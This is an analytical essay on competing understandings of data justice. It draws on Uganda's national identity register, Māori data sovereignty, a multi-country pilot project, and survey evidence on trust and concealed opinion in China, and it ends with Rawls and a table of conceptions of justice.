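In Uganda, many people who fear the national identity register also need it, and the state can harm people either by recording them or by failing to record them. The government introduced the register, popularly called Ndaga Muntu, in 2014. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* explains that the National Identification and Registration Authority takes fingerprints and facial photographs, checks each applicant's citizenship, and issues successful applicants a number and a card. Ugandans must show the card to obtain vital public services. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, ISER and Unwanted Witness, blamed the government's national security approach to the register for the wholesale exclusion of women and older people.

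WOUGNET carried out its study between November 2021 and March 2022, surveying 17 people and holding group discussions. The survey respondents were five policymakers, six developers and six members of affected communities, who included women, disabled people and LGBTIQ people. The policymakers came from government bodies and from civil-society organisations that influence policy.

WOUGNET gives inconsistent figures for its own sample. Its methodology chapter mentions 18 interviews instead of 17, and 36 workshop participants, whereas the groups listed in its summary add up to 22. Its percentages also make the results look more solid than they are. The most relevant ones come to these numbers of people:

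| Finding | Published figure | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers who had never heard of data justice | 60% | 3 of 5 |
| Policymakers who felt they had no way to question power at its source | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Developers who felt the same | 83% | 5 of 6 |
| Affected people who felt they had no way to mobilise against misuse of their data | 80% | Probably 4 of 5 |

The last figure cannot be right for six people, since 80 per cent of six is 4.8. Other results for this group, such as 33.3 per cent, fit six, so perhaps one person skipped some questions.

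All 17 people in the study had university degrees, and nearly all had unlimited daily internet access. If they could not see how to challenge the misuse of their data, an elderly villager without a card is unlikely to know how. But the study cannot show how common any opinion is in Uganda.

The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Members of affected communities mentioned illiteracy, lack of money and technical skill, and a government that left civil-society groups less and less room to work. LGBTIQ people said stigma and hostile laws kept them from negotiating with the government at all. The developers' explanations ranged from not knowing where to find a suggestion box to threats from people in power.

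Respondents strongly feared, with some reason, that NIRA and the national statistics bureau shared their data without consent. In March 2017, NIRA and the communications regulator reportedly agreed to let private telephone companies use the identity database to check who owned SIM cards, although the law strictly limited access to it. Even policymakers, who are also on the register, complained in a group interview that agencies such as NIRA sometimes shared "our information" without asking.

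WOUGNET also describes surveillance contracts that the public could not read. In 2019 the government hired the Chinese company Huawei to install cameras along major roads. Two years later it gave a Russian company a ten-year contract to put digital trackers on vehicles, motorcycles and boats. Without access to the contracts, nobody outside the government could tell who would receive the data or how long they could keep it.

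Some participants valued the same technologies. A disabled participant said that working from home made it easier to find an employer, and an LGBTIQ participant said that technology had helped the community's advocacy. They wanted to keep using technology with less danger from the people who controlled it.

### The 2026 election and after

Many of these fears have since become more pressing. *Govt lifts suspension on 10 NGOs* (Anyait, 2026) reports that the government suspended ten non-governmental organisations and froze their bank accounts on 9 January 2026. The general election took place six days later. EU SEE's *Uganda Country Focus Report 2026* (2026) describes arrests, restrictions on political activity and a nationwide internet shutdown in this period.

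*PM Nabbanja explains closure of some NGOs* (Odyek, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, defended the suspensions in July by saying that some organisations had become partisan. A government may legitimately stop charities from running election campaigns. But Uganda's government was itself a party to the election, and it silenced the organisations before offering to review their cases.

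By the end of July, the UN human rights office was warning of a growing climate of fear. According to Global Issues' *Fear grows as freedoms shrink in Uganda* (2026), reports of enforced disappearances, torture and arbitrary arrests of perceived opponents had increased since the election. Individuals and organisations that the state labels "agents of foreign influence" also face up to ten years in prison under a new Protection of Sovereignty Act, according to allAfrica's critical analysis *The Signs We Refuse to See* (2026). WOUGNET's study had foreign funding through the Data Justice project, so similar research may now be riskier.

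In November the government told the regulator to lift the ten suspensions. *Civil society welcomes Govt decision to review banned NGOs* (Agaba, 2026) describes the decision more cautiously as a review, and reports that most of the organisations' staff had lost their jobs. *Gov't lifts NGO ban, but tightens political leash* (Atiya, 2026) argues that political control has increased even so.

The minister who announced the decision, Ephraim Kamuntu, also oversees the identity register, because NIRA belongs to his Ministry of Internal Affairs. Under a 2024 law, the ministry also regulates non-governmental organisations. In allAfrica's *Identity Is the Foundation of Security, Development, Says Minister Kamuntu* (2026), he says identification is "at the heart of security of this country" and helps the government plan and deliver social programmes. Even if both statements are true, one ministry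 now controls the data and can suspend the groups most likely to challenge how the state uses it. This arrangement supports the resistance argument better than anything in the 2022 survey.

The register has grown but still misses many people. *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026), by the Ugandan organisation Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER), reports that a mass enrolment that began in May 2025 added about 6.4 million people, little more than a third of its target, and renewed or updated 14.3 million records. In September 2026, ten million people remained unregistered and 5.4 million printed cards had yet to reach their owners. NIRA had only 201 staff serving the public directly.

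Correcting some errors costs up to 200,000 shillings (about $57), roughly eight weeks' income for someone on the national poverty line. If the correction needs a formal legal process, the total can approach a million shillings.

Mistakes in the register will matter more as more organisations rely on it. According to The Independent Uganda's *NINS* (2026), NIRA declared in November 2026 that a system allowing authorised institutions to verify people's identity against the register was fully operational. Such a system could be safer than photocopied cards if it controls who can see which data. But a misspelt name could then prevent a woman from using her bank account as well as a clinic.

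The data-protection regulator has far more organisations to supervise than it can reach. Nsubuga (2026), in *Over 500,000 firms collecting Ugandans' data illegally*, reports that only about 14,000 had registered with it, as the law requires. The regulator's director, Baker Birikujja, urged people to be assertive and ask anyone who wanted their details, "be it government or private sector", why they needed them. This is sensible advice for dealing with a small business such as a photocopying shop, but it is much harder to follow when the police ask for details at a roadblock.

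### Authority over data, or law that works

Leslie and colleagues wrote of "resisting or reforming" systems of control. The Ugandan study fits "reforming" and the New Zealand study fits "resisting". If both governments fully obeyed good data-protection laws, NIRA in Uganda would stop sharing records without a lawful reason, correct mistakes cheaply and answer complaints. If the Ugandan government also stopped arresting its critics, most of the grievances in WOUGNET's study would be resolved. In New Zealand, the ministries would handle Māori data lawfully and securely, but the main Māori grievance would remain because the ministries would still be the ones handling it.

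WOUGNET asks parliament to write the six pillars into the Data Protection and Privacy Act, to repeal a provision that officials used to punish online insults, and to order the release of surveillance contracts. It asks the regulator to investigate complaints quickly and the police to stop arbitrary arrests. It also wants a checklist for software developers. The Māori participants found the same pillars too generic to be much use.

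Other Ugandan campaigners have also relied on the law. Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another* reports that in April 2022, ISER and two other groups asked the High Court to rule whether the identity system was compatible with older people's rights to health and social security. *The Ghost in the Machine*, an online case study, reports that the court ruled on 10 June 2025. But in September 2026 people still needed the card for vital services, and ISER was still asking for other ways to prove identity. It also wanted lower fees, more staff and a published assessment of the system's effects on human rights, but it did not ask the government to abolish the register.

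The regulator is sometimes an ally in this work. WOUGNET's *One Step Further* summarises a discussion that WOUGNET organised with the regulator in Kampala in August 2024. Participants said that public awareness was low, money and staff were short, and foreign companies were hard to hold to Ugandan law. WOUGNET's concern about the regulator's budget suggests that it does not consider the whole state illegitimate.

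These demands are mostly rights-based, so they only partly justify the London team's use of the Ugandan study as an example of resistance. The team may still have been right about what people felt, because an organisation that the government can suspend has good reason to ask for reform, whatever its members would prefer. Its published recommendations show what it thought it could safely and usefully request.

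Demanding that a law be applied can also be an act of resistance. In a country where the government punishes its critics, asking for the contract for a roadside camera takes courage. The method differs from the Māori one, but both challenge people who are used to making decisions without explaining them.

### Does resistance have a positive programme?

Critics may say that people learn from this understanding what to oppose but not what to build, and there is some evidence for this. In *Building data citizenship and learning to resist in the datafied society*, Carmi and Nakou (2025) interviewed practitioners from four organisations, including Big Brother Watch and Article 19, about how to mobilise people against large technology companies. It proved difficult to imagine an ideal world. Carmi and Nakou connect this difficulty with "surveillance realism", Dencik's term for the condition in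 which people have come to accept surveillance and stopped looking for alternatives.

The interviewees were professional campaigners who mainly fight abuses by very large companies. Māori participants had less trouble describing what they wanted. They called for data and AI work "by Māori, for Māori", with Māori developers setting their own questions and methods. They proposed training more Māori experts and adapting the protocols that already govern meeting houses. Te Mana Raraunga's stated purposes include better-quality Māori data, secure Māori infrastructure and sustainable Māori digital businesses. Māori-designed models of data governance contain detailed rules for parts of this programme.

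The difference probably comes from institutions. A people with meeting houses, tribal organisations and recognised guardians of knowledge can say who should take over the data. The users of a social network have no such institutions, so their campaigners find it easier to argue that Meta has too much power than to say who should have it instead.

Resistance can also involve creating data. Carmi and Nakou describe Data Against Feminicide, a project connected with activists who monitor media reports to record killings of women in Latin America that official data leaves out. By keeping their own records, the activists challenge the state's failure to count these deaths. In Taylor's terms, they are demanding visibility rather than simply opposing data.

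In some cases, though, stopping a system is enough. Demanding a constructive alternative to every harmful system assumes that some system must exist. Māori participants argued that better governance cannot fix many AI ventures because their purpose is wrong. They wanted to help decide whether anyone should build a system at all, not merely to be invited to take part.

The objection is stronger when people need the service. Ten million unregistered Ugandans would gain little if campaigners shut down the identity register while clinics still asked for cards. Opponents of the register must explain how else people would prove their identity, and ISER's demand for alternative identification is a start.

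### Who speaks for the community?

A second objection is that "the community" is rarely united. Māori belong to different iwi (tribes), hapū (subtribes) and families, and some have little contact with any tribal organisation. The specialists in the study disagreed with the rest of their movement on some points. Participants thought that instruments such as the UN declaration on Indigenous peoples had little meaning within an Indigenous framework, although Te Mana Raraunga grew out of a workshop on that declaration. Digital Natives Academy acknowledges that one person's taonga may not be another's.

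Such differences can have serious consequences. Māori tribal organisations complained that they could not obtain data about their own members from government agencies. Suppose one of them asks a ministry for health records so that it can offer members vaccinations they have missed. One member may welcome the visit, while another may not want anyone in the tribe to know about her health. The principle that Māori should govern Māori data does not settle whose wishes should prevail.

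The participants' partial answer was that anyone who wants data about a person and their family must first get that person's permission. This protects the cousin's medical file but works less well for a genealogy, which concerns hundreds of relatives. If all of them must agree, one refusal blocks everyone; otherwise, someone needs the authority to overrule it.

States have these ordinary political problems too, however. New Zealanders disagree about how their government should use health records, but nobody concludes that it must hand the records to another country. It would be unfair to require unanimity from Māori before taking their claim seriously. It is fair to ask how members choose those who decide, and how someone who disagrees can object. Digital Natives Academy says that Māori communities have an "inbuilt democracy" because people gain mana by keeping their good standing with others.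 That may restrain a leader whom everyone knows, but it is less help to members who live far away or are disliked by the others.

The problem is more acute in Uganda. WOUGNET grouped refugees, women, disabled people and LGBTIQ people as "impacted communities", but they can want opposite things from a database. One developer complained that NIRA's equipment lacked features for blind people, who would benefit if the register could record them properly. By contrast, a gay man may be safer if no official database reveals anything about his private life.

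He might also gain nothing if the government gave local communities control of such data. WOUGNET describes deeply rooted homophobia in society as well as hostile laws, so his neighbours could be as dangerous to him as the ministry. He would need a right to keep the information from both, and someone willing to enforce it.

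## Whether political climate explains the differences

The claim that political climate shapes what data justice means depends on three of the twelve pilot partners. Māori specialists and Ugandan respondents talked mostly about control by governments and large companies, while Chinese participants talked mostly about unfair prices and delivery riders. To infer that political climate made the difference, one has to assume that:

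- the participants' views resembled those of their societies, or at least of large parts of them;
- the partners asked much the same questions;
- the other nine partners found the same pattern;
- nothing else that differs between these societies explains the pattern as well.

### Small samples and different questions

According to AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*, the project held more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops. That is a lot for research of this kind, but only about ten interviews per partner. The partners also sought people who knew something about the subject. Everyone interviewed in India and everyone in the Ugandan study had a university degree, so these participants were hardly typical of their countries.

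The partners' own contacts could have produced the contrast, since a women's network in Kampala and an open-data enterprise in Shanghai probably know different kinds of people. In a hypothetical example, two countries have identical opinions, and one person in ten in each is an activist. State surveillance is named as the worst injustice involving data by 90 per cent of activists and 20 per cent of everyone else, which makes 27 per cent of the population. In the first country, a digital-rights group interviews 20 people, 15 of them activists, and about 73 per cent name surveillance. In the second, a technology association interviews 20 people, two of them activists, and about 27 per cent name it. Someone comparing the two sets of interviews would see a large national difference where none exists.

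The partners also did not ask the same questions. In India, Ananthu and Sulfath found that the London team's questions overwhelmed most people, so they wrote a shorter set and adapted it to each type of respondent (*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice India Report*, 2022). The Māori team replaced the questions altogether. In Indonesia and the Philippines, Citra and Rasidi started from their own definition, which emphasised dignity and consent. According to CIPIT's *The Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice Project* (2022), the Kenyan partner did not get ethical approval from its university in time, so a consultant from the Alan Turing Institute conducted all eight interviews.

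Many people interviewed in Pakistan, experts included, did not fully grasp data justice as a distinct concept, and explaining the six pillars took up a lot of time, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice Final Report* (2022). This is a more basic problem, because answers from people who have only just heard of an idea are weak evidence of how their society understands it.

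Adapting questions to local people is good practice for learning what matters to them, but it makes the answers hard to compare. The contrast does have some support. All the partners received the same draft from London, and its first pillar was power. That should have encouraged everyone to talk about power, yet the Chinese groups kept returning to companies. Even this support is limited, because Open Data China had written down much of that conclusion before its first interview.

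### Several understandings in one country

In India, Ananthu and Sulfath interviewed 12 people (11 by another count in the same document) and found all three understandings of data justice. This is hard to explain if political climate belongs to whole countries, because most people in a country should then understand data justice in roughly the same way.

One interviewee had studied the National Register of Citizens in the north-eastern state of Assam, and belonged to the community that suffered most from it, Muslims of Bengali descent. Applicants had to show that they descended from someone on the state's 1951 register or an old voters' list. The interviewee described the process as follows:

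1. An applicant named an ancestor and gave the person's exact address and the details of the family.
2. Software compared this with what the ancestor's other descendants had submitted. A family tree that began with a grandfather could include hundreds of people.
3. If the relatives had spelled a name or address differently, the software could exclude them.
4. To challenge the result, members of the extended family had to appear together before a tribunal.

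Unrelated families whose ancestors shared a name could receive the same code, and they then had to argue over the ancestor at the tribunal. The 1951 register had only partly covered the river islands where many Bengali Muslims live and few people can read. The final list left out 1.9 million people. The interviewee called the family-tree system a violation of basic human rights, which is a rights-based complaint against a state that the community had good reason to distrust.

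A drivers' union leader complained that if the navigation system shows a trip of 10 kilometres but a roadblock forces the driver to cover 18, the company refuses to pay for the other eight. Companies also kept drivers' personal records but refused to share them when drivers needed to prove how long they had worked. Digital Empowerment Foundation (2023), the Indian pilot partner, adds that platform workers in India count as "clients" and so lose many labour law protections.

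The resistance-oriented understanding appears on the opening pages, where Ananthu and Sulfath print a poem by Abhay Xaxa, an activist from one of India's Indigenous peoples. Xaxa rejects the labels, documents and definitions that outsiders apply to his people, and promises to make his own tools. Some government officials, by contrast, said that AI in public services could not cause such injustices because precautions were in place. The head of the national e-governance agency compared these systems to highways, where the answer to accidents is seat belts and speed limits rather than closing the road.

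Leslie and colleagues could reply that they wrote about "contexts" as well as societies, and that a Bengali Muslim in Assam lives in a different political climate from a civil servant in Delhi. This is reasonable, but it also allows a simpler explanation, that people describe the injustice that has happened to them. The union leader talks about unpaid kilometres because drivers like him lose money on them, whatever he thinks of the government. To defend the political explanation, one would have to show that people who had suffered the same harm describe it differently depending on how far they trust the authorities. The partners could hardly do that with about ten interviews each.

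The Kenyans' views differed by occupation. The three people who worked in technology either saw no imbalance of power between developers and users or blamed it mostly on poor data practices. The four from civil society were sure the imbalance existed. One of them described displaced people from the Dadaab refugee camp who still cannot get passports or driving licences because of wrong entries in the national identification system in the 1990s. CIPIT also heard that some displaced people had been offered food in exchange for permission to collect their data.

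The 21 developers and civil-society workers in CIPIT's workshop discussed rights to privacy and health. They also raised price discrimination against people who shop through voice assistants, and asked how both companies and the people whose data they use could profit. In October 2021, the Kenyan High Court had halted a national biometric identity scheme because the government had not assessed its effect on data protection, as the law required. A Kenyan might therefore sensibly distrust the government, rely on the courts and worry about prices at the same time.

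The political explanation has more support in Cameroon, where data justice in the English-speaking Northwest and Southwest regions was clearly about political power. AfroLeadership reported to the Alan Turing Institute that people there had complained of discrimination since 2016 and that the conflict had turned into a war. Residents told the researchers that data from the previous four years might be unreliable, partly because nobody could reach some areas, and some residents accused the government of skewing the data.

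By contrast, AfroLeadership reports that people in rural areas without internet connections would define data justice first of all as access to the means of producing and controlling data. It also warns that one community may see an injustice where another does not, depending on the spread of digital technology, people's awareness of their rights, local culture, and whether the area is at peace. Only the last of these factors is close to political climate, and AfroLeadership does not list trust in the government.

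### Distrust without resistance

Leslie and colleagues associate resistance with places that have a tradition of it. Several pilots suggest that people who distrust the authorities do not necessarily understand data justice as resistance.

In its report to the Alan Turing Institute, CIPESA observes that many Africans mistrust their governments' digital programmes and believe they are under surveillance, which has made them less interested in public participation. Marginalised Cameroonians had largely lost hope of data justice because their past complaints had not been resolved. Both groups distrusted the authorities but showed little sign of resisting them.

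One of the Indonesian interviews shows how resignation can resemble acceptance. Arya Susanto (a pseudonym), a scholar and supporter of the president at the time, said that Indonesians did not worry about surveillance because they were "so used to having things stolen from us". He thought they would feel differently if someone stole their bank details. On his account, people object only to economic harm, as Leslie and colleagues expect where people accept authority. But the reason he gives is that people are used to theft, and they can be used to it without thinking it legitimate.

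Arya's theory should be treated with caution because he was speaking for others and had done well out of social media. Citra and Rasidi suggest that his attitude may be "post-authoritarian" as well as Indonesian, since people who once could not speak in public may be grateful to any company that lets them. If so, his attitude would partly be an effect of political climate, though of the climate under a former dictatorship.

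Some people who do fight back choose legal protection over resistance. The Filipino activists in the same study distrusted the state, and in their workshop they also blamed the political elite and big technology companies for controlling what happens to data. Yet they emphasised data protection, a rather conventional remedy. Leslie and colleagues, citing Digital Natives Academy, concede that data protection remains central to struggles for justice in countries where data helps the state to commit violence.

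CIPESA's 25 respondents came from ten named African countries (CIPESA says eleven, but lists Uganda twice). The words they chose to capture the essence of data justice ranged from "fairness" and "data privacy" to "data feminism" and "presumption of innocence". One spoke of data colonialism, because foreign companies control most of Africa's digital data. Another, a Black African man working in Britain, complained that lenders and insurers might charge him more because of his postcode. Two or three people per country are too few to match these answers to national politics, and the last respondent's complaint was not about an African country.

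Distrust probably leads to resistance only if people also think they might succeed and have an organisation to help them. The Māori movement has had both, while many of CIPESA's and AfroLeadership's respondents described communities that had neither.

### Poverty and hope in technology

Leslie and colleagues cite the Indian and Brazilian partners for the view that people facing hunger, illness, armed conflict or poor sanitation can hardly make data justice a priority. Leslie and colleagues present this separate explanation directly after their claim about political climate, but do not ask how far it could replace that claim.

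In Delhi, the government pays tuberculosis patients 500 rupees (about $6.50) towards food during treatment. Many homeless patients cannot claim it because they lack a bank account and the scheme's identity number. Without an address they cannot get other identity documents either, and most have no mobile phone to receive the codes that confirm who they are. A homeless patient who fully trusts the government can still go without the money. She probably needs data justice to give her a record that leads to a payment, and would need the same under a government she despised.

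Rural Cameroonians also put access first. Leslie and colleagues count "access to innovation" as part of the economic understanding, which they expect to find where a large share of people accept the authorities. But a village needs electricity before it can produce digital data, whether or not its residents accept the authorities. In eastern Indonesia, a former trader who had grown up with little electricity or clean water was equally unmoved by the government's plans for digital transformation. He said he was used to living without a network and got used to having one when it came.

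Hope can have a similar effect to poverty. People whose lives have improved because of a phone may be reluctant to criticise the companies behind it. Leslie and colleagues report that some respondents preferred to stress the benefits of technology over its risks, and attribute this observation to "ITS Bolivia". No partner had that name, which seems to combine Internet Bolivia with ITS Rio in Brazil, so it is unclear whether the remark describes Bolivia or Brazil.

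A larger survey suggests that hope varies with income. Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). In emerging economies, 57 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. Emerging economies include both democracies and dictatorships, so political climate alone does not seem to explain this difference.

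In Chile, a richer country, respondents to the project's partner, Gob_Lab, disagreed about participation. Some distrusted public institutions and thought politicians and other powerful interests could easily take over any consultation. Others wanted the country to develop more expertise so that consultation would not hold technology back. The first group's distrust fits the political explanation fairly well. But Gob_Lab's respondents also objected to dividing the world into oppressors and oppressed, since a government in a poorer country may dominate its citizens and also be dominated by foreign governments and companies. If so, asking whether people accept "authority" is too vague, because they may have several authorities in mind.

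### What larger surveys can test

Surveys with thousands of respondents can at least measure trust properly. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual online survey by a public-relations firm, asks people in 28 countries whether they trust business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations to do what is right. In the 2025 edition, trust in the four institutions averaged 77 per cent in China, 76 per cent in Indonesia and 75 per cent in India, but 37 per cent in Japan.

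All three high-scoring countries had a pilot study. If trust determined how people understand data justice, the three studies should have produced similar results. But the Chinese participants talked about platforms, the Indian participants talked about pay and about exclusion from citizenship and welfare, and many of the Indonesian participants expected little to change. Perhaps trust matters less than Leslie and colleagues suggest, or perhaps the pilots reached different types of people. Online surveys like Edelman's also miss many poor people, and Edelman's probably didn't reach Bengali Muslims living on river islands.

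Pew Research Center asked a narrower question in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of about 28,000 adults in 25 countries. It found that 89 per cent of Indians and 74 per cent of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 per cent of Americans. The survey also covered Brazil and Kenya, but not China, Uganda or New Zealand, the countries on which the claim about political climate is based.

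These surveys do not show whether trust predicts which injustices people name. Someone may trust the government to regulate AI because she wants it to protect her privacy, cut her fares or keep foreign companies out. Researchers have to ask the same people about their trust in government and the injustices they see to connect trust with a particular understanding of data justice.

Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, came close to this in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). Social credit systems are commercial and government schemes that rate or blacklist people and companies, for instance for not paying debts. Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018. About 80 per cent approved of the systems, 1 per cent disapproved and the rest were neutral. Approval was strongest among older, richer, better-educated and urban people. Kostka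 explains that they saw the systems as a source of benefits and a way to promote honest dealing rather than a violation of privacy.

This is the best evidence for the economic half of the claim. People who approved of a data system tended to think about it in terms of benefits and reliable business partners. But the richer and urban respondents were also better able to benefit, for example by renting a bicycle without a deposit, so the survey cannot show whether people thought about benefits because they accepted the system or accepted it because they benefited.

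### Is the acceptance sincere?

People may tell an interviewer that they approve of a government system because they do, because they know only its good side, or because they are afraid to say otherwise. Researchers have tested the last two explanations in China.

In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao told some Chinese university students how the authorities could use the social credit system for political repression. These students supported the system significantly less than others did. Telling students that it helped to maintain social order did not increase their support, perhaps because they had often heard this before. In a separate national survey, people who had learned about the system from state media were more likely to support it. At least some of the approval therefore seems to be sincere but poorly informed.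 The experiment does not show what fully informed citizens would think, since students who read only about repression did not get a balanced account either.

To find out whether people hide their views, researchers use list experiments. Suppose they want to know how many people trust the government with their personal data. They divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many are true of them, but not which ones. The average is 1.8. The second group reads the same three statements and a fourth, "I trust the government with my personal data". Their average is 2.4. Since chance alone decided who joined which group, the extra statement must account for the difference:

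2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6, so about 60 per cent trust the government with their data

If 85 per cent say yes when asked directly, the gap of 25 percentage points is an estimate of the share of people who conceal their distrust. Respondents who answer "two" don't reveal their view, because the interviewer cannot tell which two statements they mean. Only those who answer "none" reveal their distrust, so researchers choose harmless statements so that most people can agree with at least one.

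This protection makes the results less precise. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one, the 60 per cent in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The method would be useless with ten or twenty participants, as in the pilots.

Robinson and Tannenberg ran four list experiments online for *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019). On all four questions, Chinese respondents expressed between 24.5 and 26.5 points less support for the regime than when asked directly. Carter, Carter and Schick found a larger gap in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Over 90 per cent of their respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only between 50 and 70 per cent did in list experiments. They regard these lower figures as an upper limit on support, because some people may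 still be afraid to answer honestly.

But list experiments can exaggerate concealment. People may count carelessly, especially with longer lists, and their errors then look like hidden opposition. Timothy Frye and colleagues, who used the method to estimate support for Vladimir Putin in Russia, warned in 2023 that it can artificially lower such estimates. The true level of support may therefore lie between the two methods' estimates.

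Supporters of the claim about political climate can also point out that much approval remains after allowing for concealed opinions. Carter, Carter and Schick still estimate that at least half of their respondents supported the Party. If a quarter of Kostka's respondents had hidden their real opinion of social credit, 55 per cent would still have approved. This is only an illustration, because the list experiments concerned the regime in general and people may be franker, or more positive, about a particular data system. Still, it would be wrong to dismiss Chinese acceptance as a product of fear, although whether sincere acceptance makes a system just is a separate question. Open Data China's conclusion that many citizens trust the government is probably true, though the proportion is likely to be smaller than in ordinary surveys.

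Concealment also complicates the idea of political climate, which covers both trust in the authorities and the freedom to oppose them. A woman who trusts the government and a woman who fears it may both tell a researcher that their only problem is the price of taxis. Political climate would explain the first answer by trust and the second by fear. This makes the explanation difficult to refute, and it gives little help in working out what either woman would say in private.

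### A study that would settle the matter

Existing research leaves open at least five explanations for why people in different places name different data injustices: trust, fear, resignation, poverty and personal experience of harm. A comparative study could tell them apart, but it would need a very different design from the pilots.

The choice of countries would matter more than the number of respondents in each. Political climate is mostly a feature of countries and regions, so interviewing 10,000 people in China and 10,000 in New Zealand would still yield a comparison of only two national climates. Thirty or more countries would be better, including rich and poor ones at every level of trust. Within them, researchers would need large additional samples of groups with their own history of conflict with the state, such as Māori, Bengali Muslims in Assam and English-speaking Cameroonians.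 They would then proceed roughly as follows:

1. Ask everyone, in their own language, to describe the last time someone used information about them unfairly. They should do this before they hear the words "data justice" or see any pillars.
2. Present the same case everywhere, such as the delivery app. Tell half the respondents that a company runs it and half that a ministry does. Then ask them to divide ten points between the possible complaints, which would include surveillance without consent, low pay, high prices and unwanted mapping of their land.
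3. Ask some people directly whether the government treats them unfairly through data, and others by means of a list experiment.
4. Give a randomly chosen group a true account of citizens who changed or stopped a similar system, to see whether their complaints become more ambitious.
5. Record each person's income, internet access, trust in particular authorities and experience of harm.

Each explanation predicts a different result. If trust matters most, people with similar incomes and experiences will still divide their points according to how much they trust the ministry or the company, and the list experiment will show little more than direct questions do. If fear matters most, complaints about the government will be more common in the list experiment than in answers to direct questions, especially where critics go to prison. If people are resigned, the account of a successful challenge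 should make them more critical. If poverty or personal harm explains the pattern, most of the national differences should disappear once researchers compare people in similar circumstances.

Such a study would still compare different people in different places, and countries differ in more ways than a questionnaire can record. Interviewing the same people before and after their political climate changed would help. Uganda would have been a good place to do this in 2026. Researchers could have interviewed people before the January election and again after the government suspended ten organisations and shut down the internet, to see whether they came to understand data justice as resistance or only stopped voicing complaints to researchers.

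## Whether a plural concept can still judge a society

At least some of the approval that people in China express for government data systems is probably sincere. If all of it is, the systems are harder to judge from outside. A Shanghai resident might scan her health code at a restaurant door, know roughly what the app collects and think the arrangement fair, while a privacy lawyer in Brussels thinks it unjust because nobody could refuse. If data justice has several legitimate meanings, the lawyer may seem able to say only that the system would be unjust in Belgium.

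That conclusion runs together three claims:

- Usage: people in different places use "data justice", or the nearest words they have, to mean different things.
- Legitimacy: more than one of these uses is a reasonable way to understand the idea.
- Immunity: nobody who understands the idea in one way may criticise a practice that people accept because they understand it in another.

The claim about usage only describes how people talk, so it does not establish legitimacy. Slaveholders in the American South sincerely described returning a runaway to his owner as just. A dictionary-maker would have to record that usage, but nobody has to think it reasonable.

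Legitimacy needs a separate argument. *Justice and communitarian identity politics* (2018) provides one by arguing that standards of justice should connect with the values, practices and shared identity of the society they govern. Justice may therefore require the separation of church and state in one society but not in another.

Even if societies can reasonably hold different ideas of justice, outsiders can still criticize their practices. Two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether health is the absence of disease or the ability to lead an active life, but either can still warn the other's patients that there is lead in their water. Similarly, someone with a reasonable idea of justice can get the facts wrong, apply the idea inconsistently or overlook people whom a practice harms, and an outsider may be the first to notice.

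A common argument for immunity also contradicts itself, as the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972). It starts from the premise that "right" only ever means "right for a given society" and concludes that it is wrong to interfere with other societies. That conclusion is a rule for every society, and the premise rules out such rules. A weaker people that wants protection from a stronger one needs a principle that binds the stronger one too. The Māori specialists in the New Zealand study held their government to standards that it had often ignored, and immunity would have ruled out their criticism as well as that of the lawyer in Brussels.

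The Alan Turing Institute holds that data justice depends on context, but it does not think this exempts a society from criticism either. In its literature review, it notes that most of the feminist and decolonial theorists it draws on explicitly reject cultural relativism. It also cites the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who considers European thought both indispensable and inadequate for struggles against oppression.

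### One concept and several conceptions

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) gives the standard explanation of how people can disagree about justice and still be talking about the same thing. He distinguishes the concept of justice from conceptions of it, and credits the distinction to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The concept consists of two conditions for just institutions, which Rawls thinks people with very different views can agree on. The institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between people when they assign basic rights and duties, and their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims to the advantages of social life. A conception is a set of principles that settles which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

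Taylor's definition of data justice can serve as a concept in this sense, with the rights-based, economic and resistance-oriented understandings as conceptions of it. This explains how the lawyer and the courier in the delivery case can disagree about the same thing. But Rawls concedes that the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions". A slaveholder, for example, could accept both conditions and still insist that race was not an arbitrary distinction.

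Rawls therefore needs a particular conception of justice to judge a society, and he defends one by imagining people who choose its principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited everyone, particularly the worst off. They would not let some people lose their freedom to give others a greater total of advantages, because any of them might be among those who lost it.

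Rawls's theory fits data justice imperfectly. Rawls starts from a more or less self-sufficient society and considers how its institutions should divide benefits and burdens among its members. Māori participants disputed whether New Zealand's ministries should do the dividing at all. In Fraser's terms, Rawls decides in advance both what justice is about and whose claims count.

### A map of six conceptions

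A long list of conceptions would be little help if anyone could add to it at will. To prevent this, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka use a map that the philosopher Matti Häyry devised and Rydenfelt extended. For each conception, they ask the same three questions about on what basis people have a claim to goods, who receives them, and what the goods are. They then work out how each conception would change a system like COMPAS, the risk-scoring software used in American courts.

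| Conception | Basis of the claim | Recipients | Goods | A system for decisions about detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Achievement in the market | Individuals within a society | Material goods | Puts a price on release, much as American bail does |
| Socialism | Individual need, usually assessed collectively | Individuals within a society | Material goods | Assesses what detention would do to jobs, homes and children |
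| Fundamental rights | Being human | Everyone | Rights, liberties and capabilities | Records the grounds for detention so that the person can contest them |
| Utilitarianism | Need, measured impersonally | Everyone | Well-being | Weighs the harm of detention against the harm of release |
| Communitarianism | Achievement by the community's own values | Members of the community | Well-being | Follows local practice, such as sentencing circles |
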